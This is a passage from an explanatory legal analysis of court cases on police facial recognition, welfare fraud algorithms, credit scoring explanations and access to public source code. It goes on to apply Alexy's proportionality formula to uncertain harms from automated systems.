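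Bridges argued that South Wales Police had never found out whether the software was biased, though he did not claim that it was. Their only equality assessment dated from April 2017, when the trial began, and had raised no concerns that they thought worth investigating. The High Court saw "an air of unreality" in the complaint, since there was no firm evidence that the software discriminated. The Court of Appeal said this had the order backwards, because the equality duty is meant to make an authority look for information it might otherwise miss.

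The police did have some figures. Dominic Edgell, a police constable, had reviewed the deployments from shortly after the Champions League final of 2017 until June 2018. The software had produced 290 alerts, of which 82 were true and 208 false:

| | Alerts | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 (34%) | 124 (66%) |
| Women | 102 | 18 (18%) | 84 (82%) |
| Total | 290 | 82 (28%) | 208 (72%) |

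Many of the false alerts for women involved the same two people on the watchlist. The supplier calls such a person a "lamb", someone whose features are so generic that the software keeps matching them with strangers. About 98% of the people in the true alerts and 98.5% of those in the false ones were "white north European". Edgell concluded that he had seen no bias by sex or ethnicity.

The figures could not support that conclusion, because they covered only people who had triggered an alert. To compare error rates, the police also needed to know how many men and women had walked past the cameras. There were 84 false alerts for women and 124 for men. If women made up about 40% of the crowd, both sexes had about the same risk of a false alert. If women made up half of it, their risk was about a third lower than men's, and if they made up only a quarter, it was about twice as high. The ethnicity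 figures have the same gap. Both sets of figures also leave out people on the watchlist whom the software failed to recognise, so they cannot show whether it missed some groups more often than others.

The police's barrister, Jason Beer, pointed out that the missing numbers no longer existed because the system deleted the data of everyone who did not match, and that this was a safeguard. The judges accepted the point, but said that the software might still have a built-in bias, that somebody needed to test for it, and that Edgell was not an expert. A force can do this testing without keeping any data about the public by running the software on volunteers whose sex and ethnicity it knows.

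### Two witnesses and a secret training set

Facial recognition software learns from a large collection of example faces, its training data. Anil Jain, a professor of computer science at Michigan State University, gave evidence for Bridges that an unbalanced collection can make the software raise more false alarms for some groups, or miss more of their true matches. Checking for this would require at least the numbers of men and women, and of people from different ethnic groups, in the collection, which the police did not know.

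Paul Roberts, a witness for the other side who worked for the supplier, said that Jain had described facial recognition in general and not this product, which the company trained in its own laboratories and updated about once a year. He said the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities from around the world. The company would not release the exact make-up of the data because it was commercially sensitive.

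Jain conceded that he could not say whether the software discriminated, because he had no access to the data. He added that nobody else could rule it out from Roberts's general description either.

The Court of Appeal declined to choose between the two witnesses, since that is not a court's job in judicial review. It also did not need to, because the police had never tried to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent checks, that the software had no unacceptable bias. They had obtained Roberts's statement only because Bridges sued. The supplier's wish for confidentiality "may be understandable", but it did not release a public authority from a duty it alone had to perform.

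This gives a public authority a reason to secure the right to test a product, or to have someone else test it, before buying it. A police force that signs a contract without that right may later be unable to comply with the law. The duty requires only reasonable steps and "does not require the impossible". An authority that found a small bias, considered it rigorously and went ahead would have complied with the duty, although it might then face a separate claim for discrimination.

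The judges granted a declaration that the police had breached the duty, but did not order them to stop using the technology. They said they hoped that all forces planning to use it would check for bias.

### How much does a human check prove?

The High Court had relied on what it called a failsafe, the requirement that at least two people, including a police officer, decide to act on an alert before anyone approached a member of the public. The Court of Appeal held that this did not satisfy the equality duty, because the duty concerns what an authority finds out about its software, and an officer comparing two photographs finds out nothing about the software. Officers also make mistakes. In criminal trials, English judges warn juries that identification evidence can be wrong, particularly when the witness has never seen the person before, and an officer looking at an alert usually has not.

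The facts of Bridges gave some support to this caution. Two of the ten alerts in the Cardiff shopping street were wrong, and the judgment records that officers took no action in one of them, which implies that they did in the other. Similarly, officers in London doubted the match that flagged Shaun Thompson but questioned him anyway. Because the software picks out lookalikes, its wrong matches are likely to be harder for an officer to judge than two random faces. Reviewers also cannot correct a match that the software missed.

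A human check still has value under the proportionality test because it reduces the harm from false alerts. Reviewers of EU air passengers, for example, rejected most of the software's matches. Courts have given the check less weight when the authority could not show how it worked, as in the SyRI case, where nobody outside the authority knew how analysts selected the files to pursue. To settle the matter, an authority can fairly easily record how often reviewers reject a match, how long they take, and how often they are wrong, broken down by group.

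### Why most alerts can be wrong

The share of alerts that are false depends on the crowd as well as the software. Suppose cameras scan 50,000 faces in a day, and five belong to people on the watchlist. The software detects 90% of the people on the list and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

- True alerts: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5
- False alerts: 49,995 × 0.001 = about 50

Only about one alert in twelve is right, so a campaigner could truthfully say that more than nine in ten are wrong, while the supplier could truthfully say that the software clears 99.9% of innocent passers-by. If 50 wanted people had walked past instead of five, the same software would have produced 45 true alerts and still about 50 false ones, so nearly half would have been right.

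The proportion of wanted people in the crowd, called the base rate, also affects the Bridges figures. If a smaller proportion of the women than of the men passing the cameras were wanted, a larger share of the alerts for women would be false even if the software treated every face alike. The gap between 82% and 66% is therefore weak evidence of bias, just as Edgell's statistics were weak evidence of its absence.

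London's cameras produce far fewer false alerts than the example. Arturo Lonighi, a statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, analysed the 130 deployments in the first eight months of the new London policy, and Holgate and Farbey recorded his results. Positive identifications averaged 0.06% of the watchlist, or about nine per deployment on an average list of 15,537 people. The average deployment scanned about 13,000 people, which would have produced about 13 false alerts at the hypothetical error rate. London had 12 in total between January and early October 2025.

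Such figures counter the objection that the software is mostly wrong, but a court weighing fair balance would need more evidence. An identification does not always lead to an arrest, and the figures do not show what the nine people were wanted for or whether officers would have found them anyway. The Strasbourg judges made much the same criticism of the British DNA statistics in S. and Marper.

### Proving that the police used the software

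Nikolay Glukhin, who had protested in Moscow with a cardboard figure, had to persuade the European Court of Human Rights that the police had used facial recognition, although Russian law did not require them to record its use. The police report on how officers identified him mentioned only "operational-search activities", and the Russian courts dismissed his complaint about those activities without examining it.

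The European Court of Human Rights relied on the speed of the identification, the government's silence, and public reports that Russian police had identified many other protesters this way. It also treated the government's reliance on the decree about cameras in the underground as an implicit admission.

The judges expressly took into account how hard it was for him to prove his case when the state kept no official record. A government therefore benefits less than it might expect from not keeping one. Gaps in Russia's account of the legal rules also counted against it. The government cited no court decisions that narrowed the very wide power to process biometric data, and described no procedure for authorising or supervising its use.

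The inference depended on unusually strong circumstances. Someone whom software has given a high risk score without their knowledge may notice only a letter or an extra inspection, which has many possible explanations. A duty to keep records and notify such people helps them more than a generous rule of proof.

### A mathematician's evidence that the judges refused

In Thompson and Carlo, the claimants tried to show with numbers that the London policy placed no real limit on where police could use the cameras. Martin Utley, a University College London professor who usually applies mathematical modelling to health care, used public data to estimate that crime hotspots covered 47% of the city and that another 38% was close enough to count as access routes, making 85% in all.

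Lindsey Chiswick, who is responsible for facial recognition at the Metropolitan Police, replied that Utley had included private gardens, buildings and the Thames, where nobody could park a camera van. In the police's model, hotspots covered 25% of London, and the parts of them where a van could operate covered 7.6%. Utley then counted only roads and paths and still got 62%.

The judges thought the size of the area did not show whether officers could act arbitrarily, so they did not decide whose model was better. Utley's work also covered only one part of the policy and left out constraints such as the rules on watchlists. The claimants wanted to argue that police could choose any busy place, but their lawyers had never asked Utley to study how busy the places were. On that point the judges found Chiswick's evidence powerful. The cameras had recorded about 97 faces a minute at a shopping centre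 in Shepherd's Bush and about nine a minute in Thornton Heath, yet both were hotspots. Busy places such as Tate Modern did not qualify.

The judges also warned that, in general, judicial review rarely needs experts, because the court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its policy was good. They refused part of the police's evidence as well, and compared the exchange of reports to a game of ping pong.

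If the claimants had argued proportionality, the court would probably have had to decide whether 7.6% or 62% was more accurate, which it could hardly have done without expert help.

### Explaining a score without revealing the formula

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her as a poor risk. She asked the credit scorer for an explanation under the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The scorer told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and refused to say more, citing its trade secrets. The information it did provide suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the phone company's decision harder to understand.

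An Austrian court ruled in her favour, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already done enough. She went back to court in Vienna, where the judges appointed an expert to say what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which people received the same value. The expert also said the company should supply scores it had calculated with the same formula over the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how far the right went.

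The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that the customer could understand which of her data it used and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow them. The complexity of the system did not excuse the company from this duty. One acceptable method might be to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. A company can do that by running its system again with different inputs, even if nobody can fully explain how the system works.

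The Court also held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to a court or the data protection regulator, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the individual may see. Austrian law normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake, but the Court held that EU law does not allow a state to fix the result in advance.

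In Bridges, by contrast, the supplier kept the training data secret from the police, the expert and the judges. Under the EU procedure, a judge would at least have seen the material. However, the judge may not understand it, and the Vienna court needed an expert just to work out what to ask for. The person affected also cannot point out mistakes in the material.

The ruling concerned a private company and the GDPR, which does not apply to policing. The right to an explanation also applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. An authority that uses human reviewers as a safeguard against error may therefore argue that it owes people no explanation. The Dutch state had made a similar argument about its analysts in the SyRI case.

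### Should the public see the source code?

The BOSCO program lets electricity suppliers check whether a customer counts as vulnerable and so qualifies for a discount. In 2018, Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for public transparency, asked the responsible ministry for the program's documentation. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification, test results and other documents explaining how the program worked, but not the source code.

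Two courts upheld the refusal to publish the code. In 2024 the National High Court accepted that the state owned intellectual property in the program and that publishing the code would help attackers. An official who managed the system had warned that attackers could find an unknown flaw and use it to reach data on applicants' incomes, disabilities or experience of gender-based violence. The court noted that Civio had not disproved this. It added that Civio did not need the code to secure lawful decisions, because anyone refused the discount could challenge that decision. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025), written while the appeal was pending, called intellectual property an excuse.

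The Tribunal Supremo reversed the ruling on 11 September 2025 and held that the code should be provided. Civio had wanted to exclude the security arguments because the transparency council had not relied on them, but the judges refused, so the government could make its full case. The judges also held that officials have no discretion to withhold information, and that a limit on access is lawful only if it is justified and proportionate to what it protects in the particular circumstances. The lower court had therefore been wrong to expect Civio to disprove the danger.

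The Spanish Supreme Court gave the request for source code extra weight because software that decides on people's rights creates new risks, especially when those rights are social benefits for people in need. Citizens must be able to understand the basics of how such a system works, and this "may require" access to its source code. According to OBSERVACOM's *Spanish Supreme Court recognizes the right to access the source code*, the ruling means that the state cannot invoke intellectual property to prevent public scrutiny.

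In BOSCO, the judges applied proportionality to the government's secrecy about its software. The case did not concern privacy or whether the government should use the software. Public authorities normally argue that an intrusive system is proportionate, but here the ministry had to defend its refusal to disclose one. In the earlier SyRI case, the judges counted secrecy against the state but refused to order disclosure of the risk models.

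The Austrian phone customer needed an explanation that she could understand and use to dispute one result, and a formula would not have given her that. Civio wanted to check whether the program applied the legal conditions correctly to everyone, and the code is the best evidence of that. As a fallback, it had asked for only the part of the code that makes the decision, so that it could compare it with the law. This comparison works for a program that follows rules written by people. In a machine-learning system, the decision depends mostly on the trained weights, so the source code alone would reveal much less.

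The security worry deserves more attention than Civio's word "excuse" suggests, because the databases behind BOSCO are sensitive. But hiding code does not remove its flaws, and it hides ordinary mistakes from the people they harm. An authority with a specific concern could remove the sensitive parts or fix the flaws before publishing the code.

### What courts have tested lightly

Courts have asked much less about whether these systems achieve anything. In the SyRI, Hesse and Hamburg, and passenger-screening cases, the judges accepted with little or no evidence of results that the systems were suitable. In Bridges, the Court of Appeal did not examine whether two arrests in two deployments were worth the effort.

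Sometimes a system's effectiveness does not affect the outcome of a case. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the police used facial recognition to find Glukhin within a week, but Russia lost because he had done nothing that justified using it to look for him.

Less intrusive alternatives have received even less attention. Bridges did not raise the point on appeal, so the judges never compared the camera van with the obvious alternative of sending the same officers to look for some of the 382 people on one day's list of outstanding warrants. The SyRI claimants did propose an alternative, but without access to the agencies' data they could not easily show that it would be enough. In theory the state has to justify an interference, but in practice claimants have had to do much of the work of identifying alternatives and showing that they would be enough.

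The leniency is partly justified while a tool is new, and judges have no special knowledge of policing or fraud control. But after several years of use, an authority should be able to say how many people it found through the system, how serious the cases were, and how many it would have found without it. The judges in S. and Marper went through the government's best cases one by one, which shows that courts can ask such questions.

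London may offer the best material for such an examination. The police there publish figures on their deployments, and their policy tells officers to refuse a deployment if a less intrusive method would do. The 2026 case concerned only the text of that policy, so the judges did not look at how often officers have refused, or what other methods they considered first.

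## What changed after the rulings?

SyRI is the only system in these cases that a government is known to have given up after losing in court. Police in Hesse use their analysis software about as often as before the Constitutional Court's 2023 ruling, and British police scan far more faces than when Edward Bridges sued. But German and British authorities have rewritten their rules, and two new complaints in Germany will test whether the changes there go far enough.

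### The Netherlands gave up SyRI

Tamara van Ark, the state secretary for social affairs, told parliament on 23 April 2020 that the government would not appeal. In a letter published by the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2020), she wrote that SyRI could no longer run in its existing form. No projects were under way, no agency had applied for one for some time, and the ministry would not consider new applications.

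In the same letter to the Tweede Kamer, she gave as a further reason that SyRI had not proved effective or useful to the agencies. A fraud tool has to be both, as well as properly safeguarded. The Hague judges had accepted SyRI as suitable without seeing any results, and this admission came eleven weeks after their ruling, too late to affect it. It also makes SyRI weak evidence of what a court can stop, because the ministry was giving up a tool it hardly used.

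The ruling did affect other Dutch authorities. According to Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*, the employment agency began reviewing its own fraud systems in response, and many municipal councils questioned whether similar local systems were legal. The tax service also shut down a fraud-detection system, but it did so after investigations by the data protection authority. Van Ark promised a wider review of risk models in social security.

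Meanwhile the government was pursuing a bill on data processing by partnerships of authorities. Platform Burgerrechten, one of the SyRI claimants, wrote to the cabinet about the bill in May 2020 and pointed out that ministers had just chosen not to contest the judgment (*Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden*, 2020). The Hague court had objected only to missing safeguards, so its ruling did not prevent a new law on sharing data.

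### Hesse amended its law, then widened it

The German ruling prompted a wave of legislation. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, compares the ruling with almost three dozen earlier decisions on how the security authorities handle information, in which the Constitutional Court also asked for repairs without rejecting the tool altogether. Dirk Peglow, the head of a detectives' union, urged every state to pass a legal basis for analysis software as fast as possible, complaining that colleagues were still fighting criminal networks with the methods of twenty years ago.

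Hesse amended its police law in 2023. *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026) gives the fullest technical account of the result. The Chaos Computer Club, an association of German hackers, submitted this opinion to the Constitutional Court in March 2026. The club opposes the software, so its legal conclusions represent one side, but it quotes the statute closely.

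The new law keeps data from bugged homes and remote computer searches out of the platform. It requires that fewer officers have access as the amount of data they can reach increases, and it permits more complex analysis when the reason for it is more serious. The law allows seven broad kinds of police data, including case-management records and the contents of seized devices, and sets a storage period only for telephone traffic data, normally two years.

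On 13 December 2024 the state parliament lifted restrictions on the use of AI. According to the official reasons for the change, AI should extend what hessenDATA can do. This may be the law's weakest point, because the 2023 ruling let police start analysing data before an identifiable danger exists only if the statute excludes self-learning systems. The law does require methods that work reliably and are largely free of errors and discrimination. Kurz and colleagues think today's language models cannot meet that standard, partly because their results are hard to reproduce and retrace. If they are right, the law allows AI in general but rules out language models, the kind police are most likely to want next.

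Police practice in Hesse seems to have changed little. Journalists reported in 2025 that the state's police used the software about 15,000 times a year, compared with about 14,000 cases a year cited at the hearing before the ruling. The two figures may not count quite the same thing, but they don't suggest that use fell. The journalists also found that the police had not reduced the data going into the system, and had only hidden some results from the roughly 2,000 officers who use it.

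Hiding results protects people because officers cannot act on a match they cannot see. But it does not help if pooling the data is itself the problem, as Botta (2026) argues in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*. On this view, the interference begins when police merge the records of suspects, victims and witnesses into one permanent pool, before anyone runs an analysis, and laws that set no storage periods or thresholds for merging are unconstitutional. The 2023 ruling concentrated on when police may run an analysis, so accepting this argument would take the court a step further. Bergemann and Kinz (2026) complain in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts* that the court explained at length how legislators could make analysis less intrusive, mainly by choosing which data to include, but legislators have hardly used the advice.

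### The complaints still waiting

GFF, the civil rights organisation behind the 2023 case, filed a complaint against Hesse's amended law in June 2024 (1 BvR 1557/24). GFF argues that the legislature left essential rules to the police. The 2023 ruling let parliaments leave many technical details to the authorities, provided the authorities publish their rules, so the judges will have to decide how much the statute itself must specify.

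A second complaint, from July 2025, concerns Bavaria's police platform VeRA, which also runs on Palantir's Gotham. The heise online article *Constitutional complaint against Palantir deployment in Bavaria* reports that Bavarian law lets police use VeRA before a concrete danger exists, and that officers have used it for property crimes. The complaint, GFF's *Verfassungsbeschwerde Art. 61a BayPAG* (2025), argues that the law barely limits the type and amount of data. GFF also says the police used the platform for at least a year without any legal basis.

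The court has decided neither case. According to GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, the court has dealt with only one later complaint, against the police law of North Rhine-Westphalia. GFF lodged it in October 2022, the state amended the law extensively in late 2025, and the court declined to hear the case in February 2026. The state's police may still use Gotham. A state can rewrite a law while a complaint against it is pending, and the complainants may then have to start again against the new text.

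### The federal government wants the same tools

The federal government has also proposed new powers in three bills on digital investigations, which had their first debate on 8 July 2026 (previewed in dpa-AFX's *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei* (2026)). The bills would allow automated data analysis and internet searches by face, and would give new search powers to the migration office as well as the police. At a parliamentary hearing on 21 September, experts' views ranged from approval to complete rejection, according to the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026). Köver (2026), in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*, stresses the experts who called the bills unconstitutional. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, objects that the bills leave open how to prevent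 discrimination, keep humans in control and give people an effective remedy. In late October the analysis powers were still at the planning stage, according to the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026).

Two other laws have passed, including a new Federal Police Act. The Bundestag adopted it on 25 September after a failed attempt in July, and the chamber of state governments agreed (Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026)). The July version included live facial recognition and the use of AI (taz's *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung* (2026)).

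On 13 November the Bundestag reformed the law on the intelligence services by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions. According to the Bundestag's *Namentliche Abstimmungen* (2026), the reform aims to strengthen the services and carry out requirements of the Constitutional Court. In *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?*, Buchheim and Harnisch (2026) think the reform's AI powers escape many established requirements because legislators felt the matter was urgent. They are also puzzled that the law restrains the foreign and domestic services differently when, in their view, the domestic service needs closer control.

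### London's police rewrote their policy before a court could judge it

The Metropolitan Police decided on 14 March 2024 to review their facial recognition policy, three weeks after officers stopped Shaun Thompson. He and Silkie Carlo sued ten weeks after that decision, so the lawsuit affected the review's timetable but did not prompt it. The police asked the court to pause the case, the claimants did not agree, and a judge paused it until 11 September, the day the new policy was published. The police accepted that parts of the old policy were unclear and could make it look more permissive than they intended.

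No court has ruled on the force's old rules for live facial recognition, and Holgate and Farbey note that nobody showed them any part of those rules. The rules had governed its use since January 2020, when the force moved from trials to regular use, and they applied when the software mistook Thompson for his brother.

The new policy is stricter than the South Wales rules that failed in 2020. A deployment must meet all of the policy's conditions, and police must delete a watchlist within 24 hours. For a crime hotspot, an officer must also name the main types of offence there, which partly determines who goes on the list. But the permitted types include theft, criminal damage, drugs, fraud, breach of bail and immigration offences. These cover much of everyday crime, so officers have to give a reason, but the rule excludes few places.

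### Scanning has grown, and a statute is on the way

In the first eight months of their new policy, London's police scanned more than three times as many faces as South Wales Police may have scanned in two years. London is much bigger, which explains part of the difference, but the technology has also spread. The government has spent £11 million to triple the number of camera vans for forces in England and Wales, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). In August 2026 eight campaign groups asked Nottinghamshire Police to stop a planned roll-out, which the force had defended as "just another tool" (Collings (2026), in *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt*). The Home Office also plans to use live facial recognition for administrative immigration enforcement. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends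 immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) quotes a campaigner's warning that errors in immigration records could lead the system to flag the wrong people.

The government cites results to justify using the technology. Fixed cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests in a six-month trial, about one a day, and the police reported 10.5% less crime there than a year earlier. A comparison with a single earlier year does not show that the cameras caused the fall. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, officers used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Most of those stopped had done nothing to justify an arrest, though the stops may have been useful as checks.

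Ministers now want a statute. They consulted from December 2025 to February 2026 and replied on 4 November. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the Home Office promises specific powers and duties, and an independent body to monitor compliance. That body could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. Software would need independent testing for bias. The Court of Appeal had faulted South Wales Police for neglecting such testing. Police could use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in an area and the use is proportionate.

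A statute that allows deployment wherever wanted people "could" be might demand less than the current London policy, because in a city that size they could be almost anywhere busy. If it requires specific information about particular people, it would end most hotspot deployments. The existing Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner supports the plan but wants lawmakers to define the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), which names the Police Reform Bill as the legislation to be used.

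### How long the cases took

| System | Start | Judgment | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | 2014 (explicit legal basis) | February 2020 | About 6 years |
| EU air passenger screening | 2016 (directive adopted) | June 2022 | About 6 years |
| hessenDATA | 2017 (software bought) | February 2023 | Over 5 years |
| South Wales facial recognition | May 2017 | August 2020 | 3 years 3 months |
| Moscow facial recognition (Glukhin) | August 2019 | July 2023 | Almost 4 years |
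| London facial recognition | 2016 (first trials) | April 2026, appeal planned | About 10 years |

Some of this delay comes before anyone sues. The judgment in Thompson's case came just over two years after officers stopped him.

Frontier AI developers now release new models every few months. Even at two releases a year, a case as quick as Bridges would outlast six versions. Reviews of police software can already go out of date in the same way, on a smaller scale. The supplier in Bridges updated its software about once a year, so it had probably replaced the version used in Cardiff two or three times by the appeal judgment. In Bavaria, a research institute examined Palantir's software in 2023 at a cost of €430,000, and Kurz and colleagues think the current version is probably significantly different.

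The delay matters less if the court rules on the power to use such software, because that ruling also applies to replacements, while a finding about one version's errors quickly goes out of date. ntv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026) reports that Hesse's Palantir licence is due to expire in 2027, possibly before the court decides the new complaint. The judgment would still bind the police if they switched to another product.

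### Real limits, or better drafting?

One reading of this record is that governments learn from rulings how to draft powers that survive legal challenge, and police then use those powers more. The British government came close to saying this in December 2025, when the Home Office maintained in a consultation paper that police could already use facial recognition lawfully, but wanted a more specific law so that they could use it "at significantly greater scale". The wave of German legislation also supports this reading.

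The other reading is that police have to meet new thresholds. Hesse has to exclude some of the most sensitive data, London officers must justify each location and watchlist, and a British force could soon face an injunction. Growth in use does not by itself refute this, because the thresholds apply to each use, not to the total. Without the rulings, the same software might have spread just as fast under looser rules.

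The evidence so far favours the first reading, though not conclusively. If the 2023 ruling had imposed a demanding threshold in Hesse, the number of analyses should have dropped, since most had relied on the power that the court rejected. The number stayed steady, which police could explain by showing that they now run simpler analyses or that they had good grounds all along. To show either, they would have to publish at least a summary of the reasons they record for each analysis, and how often a supervisor rejected them.

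The pending Hesse case should settle part of the question. If the court upholds the amended law, that will show that a parliament can meet its standard without any visible drop in use. If it strikes the law down, the only rules it will have approved for using hessenDATA to prevent crime are the temporary ones its judges wrote in 2023.

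## How can a court weigh a harm that is uncertain?

In the cases so far, there was seldom any doubt that the state had intruded, such as by keeping someone's DNA or scanning their face. The main uncertainty was what the state gained. Software can also create a risk of harm that may never happen. For example, a model that summarises files for a benefits office might invent a fact about an applicant, and nobody may know how often. A court that waits for proof of harm will usually rule after the damage is done, but one that treats every possible harm as certain could block almost any new tool.

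Robert Alexy, a legal philosopher at the University of Kiel, devised the best-known method of accounting for uncertainty in balancing. The method helps to show which judgements a court has to make and how much depends on each, though the German Constitutional Court does not calculate with it.

### Two laws and a formula

*On Balancing and Subsumption* (Alexy, 2003) sets out two laws that apply only to fair balance, the last step of the proportionality test. The first is that the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. The second is that the more serious an interference with a right is, the more certain its underlying premises must be.

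To apply the first law, a court grades each side as light, moderate or serious. It grades the benefit by the damage the competing principle would suffer if the state did nothing, so both grades measure damage.

Alexy's main example is a German case about the satirical magazine Titanic, which mocked a paraplegic reserve officer. It called him a "born Murderer", as though that were his surname at birth, and in a later issue a "cripple". A regional court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks in damages. The Constitutional Court considered the damages a serious interference with free expression, because they could make the magazine more cautious. The first phrase belonged to a running joke about invented birth names, so the harm to the officer was moderate at most and the damages for it were disproportionate. The second phrase humiliated him, which was also a serious harm, so the judges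 let the damages for it stand.

The full formula gives the weight of the right in the particular case:

(Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) ÷ (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

The terms marked i belong to the right that the state limits, and those marked j to the competing right or public interest.

- I is the intensity of the harm to that side: 1 for light, 2 for moderate, 4 for serious.
- W is the abstract weight, which reflects how important the right or interest is in general, whatever the facts. Life has a greater abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes. If the two weights are equal, they cancel out.
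- R is the reliability of the factual premises: 1 if they are reliable, 1/2 if they are plausible, and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false. These grades follow three levels of strictness with which the German court reviews a legislature's factual assumptions.

The right prevails if the result is above 1, and the measure stands if it is below 1. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, and Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature.

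Alexy applies this to a German ruling that upheld the criminal ban on cannabis. The ban certainly limited people's liberty, so R for liberty was 1. The judges found the legislature's belief that the ban was necessary only "maintainable", or plausible, so R for public health was 1/2. The danger to public health could therefore weigh at most 4 × 1/2 = 2. Since the court upheld the ban, Alexy infers that the interference with liberty was at most moderate.

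That inference works backward from the result to the premise. Someone who considers prosecuting people for cannabis possession a serious interference would assign it a 4, get a ratio of 2 and conclude that the court should have struck down the ban.

### The same harm at different levels of proof

Suppose the benefits office wants to use its model to find fraud. People might wrongly lose the money they live on, which is serious (4). The office would catch more fraud, a moderate benefit (2), and has reliable evidence of this (1). The abstract weights are equal. The result then depends on how well the evidence supports the harm:

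- Not evidently false: (4 × 1/4) ÷ (2 × 1) = 1/2, and the measure stands.
- Plausible: (4 × 1/2) ÷ (2 × 1) = 1, a stalemate.
- Reliable: (4 × 1) ÷ (2 × 1) = 2, and the measure falls.

Now suppose the office refuses to publish the results of its pilot. The court can no longer treat the benefit as reliable, and the ratios change:

| Evidence of harm | Benefit reliable (1) | Benefit plausible (1/2) | Benefit not evidently false (1/4) |
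|---|---|---|---|
| Not evidently false (1/4) | 1/2, stands | 1, stalemate | 2, falls |
| Plausible (1/2) | 1, stalemate | 2, falls | 4, falls |
| Reliable (1) | 2, falls | 4, falls | 8, falls |

Withholding evidence of the benefit weakens the office's case in every row. If the evidence is equally poor on both sides, the reliabilities cancel out and the office loses because the harm is graver.

But the office also holds most of the evidence of harm, such as its error rates and the decisions it later reversed. If it publishes its successes and withholds its errors, the harm stays at 1/4 and the measure stands. The formula therefore needs a rule about which side missing evidence counts against. The Hague court supplied one in the SyRI case when it counted the secrecy of the risk model against the state.

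*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a rule for AI based on the Indian Supreme Court's 2017 ruling that privacy is a fundamental right. If a benefit depends on a claim about a person, it should count only as far as the institution can substantiate the claim, and the affected person should not have to disprove it. A benefit that the institution can show in some other way still counts. For example, a trial may show that automatic summaries save doctors time without showing that they preserve the clinical meaning of the notes.

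The rule covers benefits, and a court would need a matching one for harms. It could presume that missing error rates are high until the authority produces them. Alexy's second law supports this approach, since its wording requires certainty only from whoever justifies the interference. But his formula also discounts the right when the harm is uncertain, which helps the state.

With that discount, on the three-step scale with equal abstract weights, a predicted harm rated only "not evidently false" can never defeat a measure with a certain benefit, however small the benefit. The harm weighs at most 4 × 1/4 = 1, and a light but certain benefit also weighs 1. Losing thousands of lives gets the same top grade, 4, as losing welfare payments.

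Alexy allows a finer scale, which divides each of the three grades into three and assigns the nine steps values that double from 1 to 256. In his example of a life sentence for dropping a cigar stub in the street, the prisoner's freedom outweighs clean streets by 256 to 1. On this scale, a very serious harm at reliability 1/4 weighs 64 and a benefit in the middle of the moderate grade weighs 16, so the measure that passed on the three-step scale fails on the same evidence. If the court also refines the reliability scale, which Alexy permits, and rates that evidence at 1/256, the harm weighs 1 and the measure passes.

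Reliability also differs from probability. An authority may know very reliably that an accident will happen once in a thousand uses. The formula has no separate term for probability, so a court has to account for it by lowering either the intensity or the reliability.

### How courts handle risk in practice

Judges mostly set thresholds instead of multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity. In its 2006 case on profiling to find terrorists, the German Constitutional Court said that police can act on a lower probability and fewer facts when the threatened harm is graver and the intrusion lighter. For an intrusion as serious as profiling, it required a concrete danger.

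Gorzoni, in *Structuring balancing within rational standards?*, reads this reasoning as close to Alexy's second law, although the court never used the formula. The formula's numbers do fit the reasoning. Profiling was serious and certain, so it weighs 4. A terrorist attack is also serious, but if the danger is only plausible, it weighs 2 and the profiling is disproportionate. Facts pointing to a concrete danger would raise the weight of the attack to 4 and restore the state's discretion.

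Gorzoni also describes how the court reached its rating of "serious". The court considered the number of uninvolved people, what the combined data could reveal, and whether the search could stigmatise Muslims. It compared the operation with the search for Red Army Faction terrorists in the 1970s, when police looked for people who paid their electricity bills in cash. The earlier search was aimed at known criminals, while the later one looked for people who might commit a crime one day.

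In those cases the uncertain harm was the one the state wanted to prevent. Courts have occasionally also given weight to an uncertain harm that the state itself might cause. In S. and Marper, the Strasbourg judges would not discount the possibility that advances in genetics would one day affect private life in ways nobody could yet foresee. This helped persuade them that keeping cell samples was an interference. In the 2023 ruling, the German court avoided judging likelihood by assessing what the law allowed police to do, whether or not they had the technology to do it.

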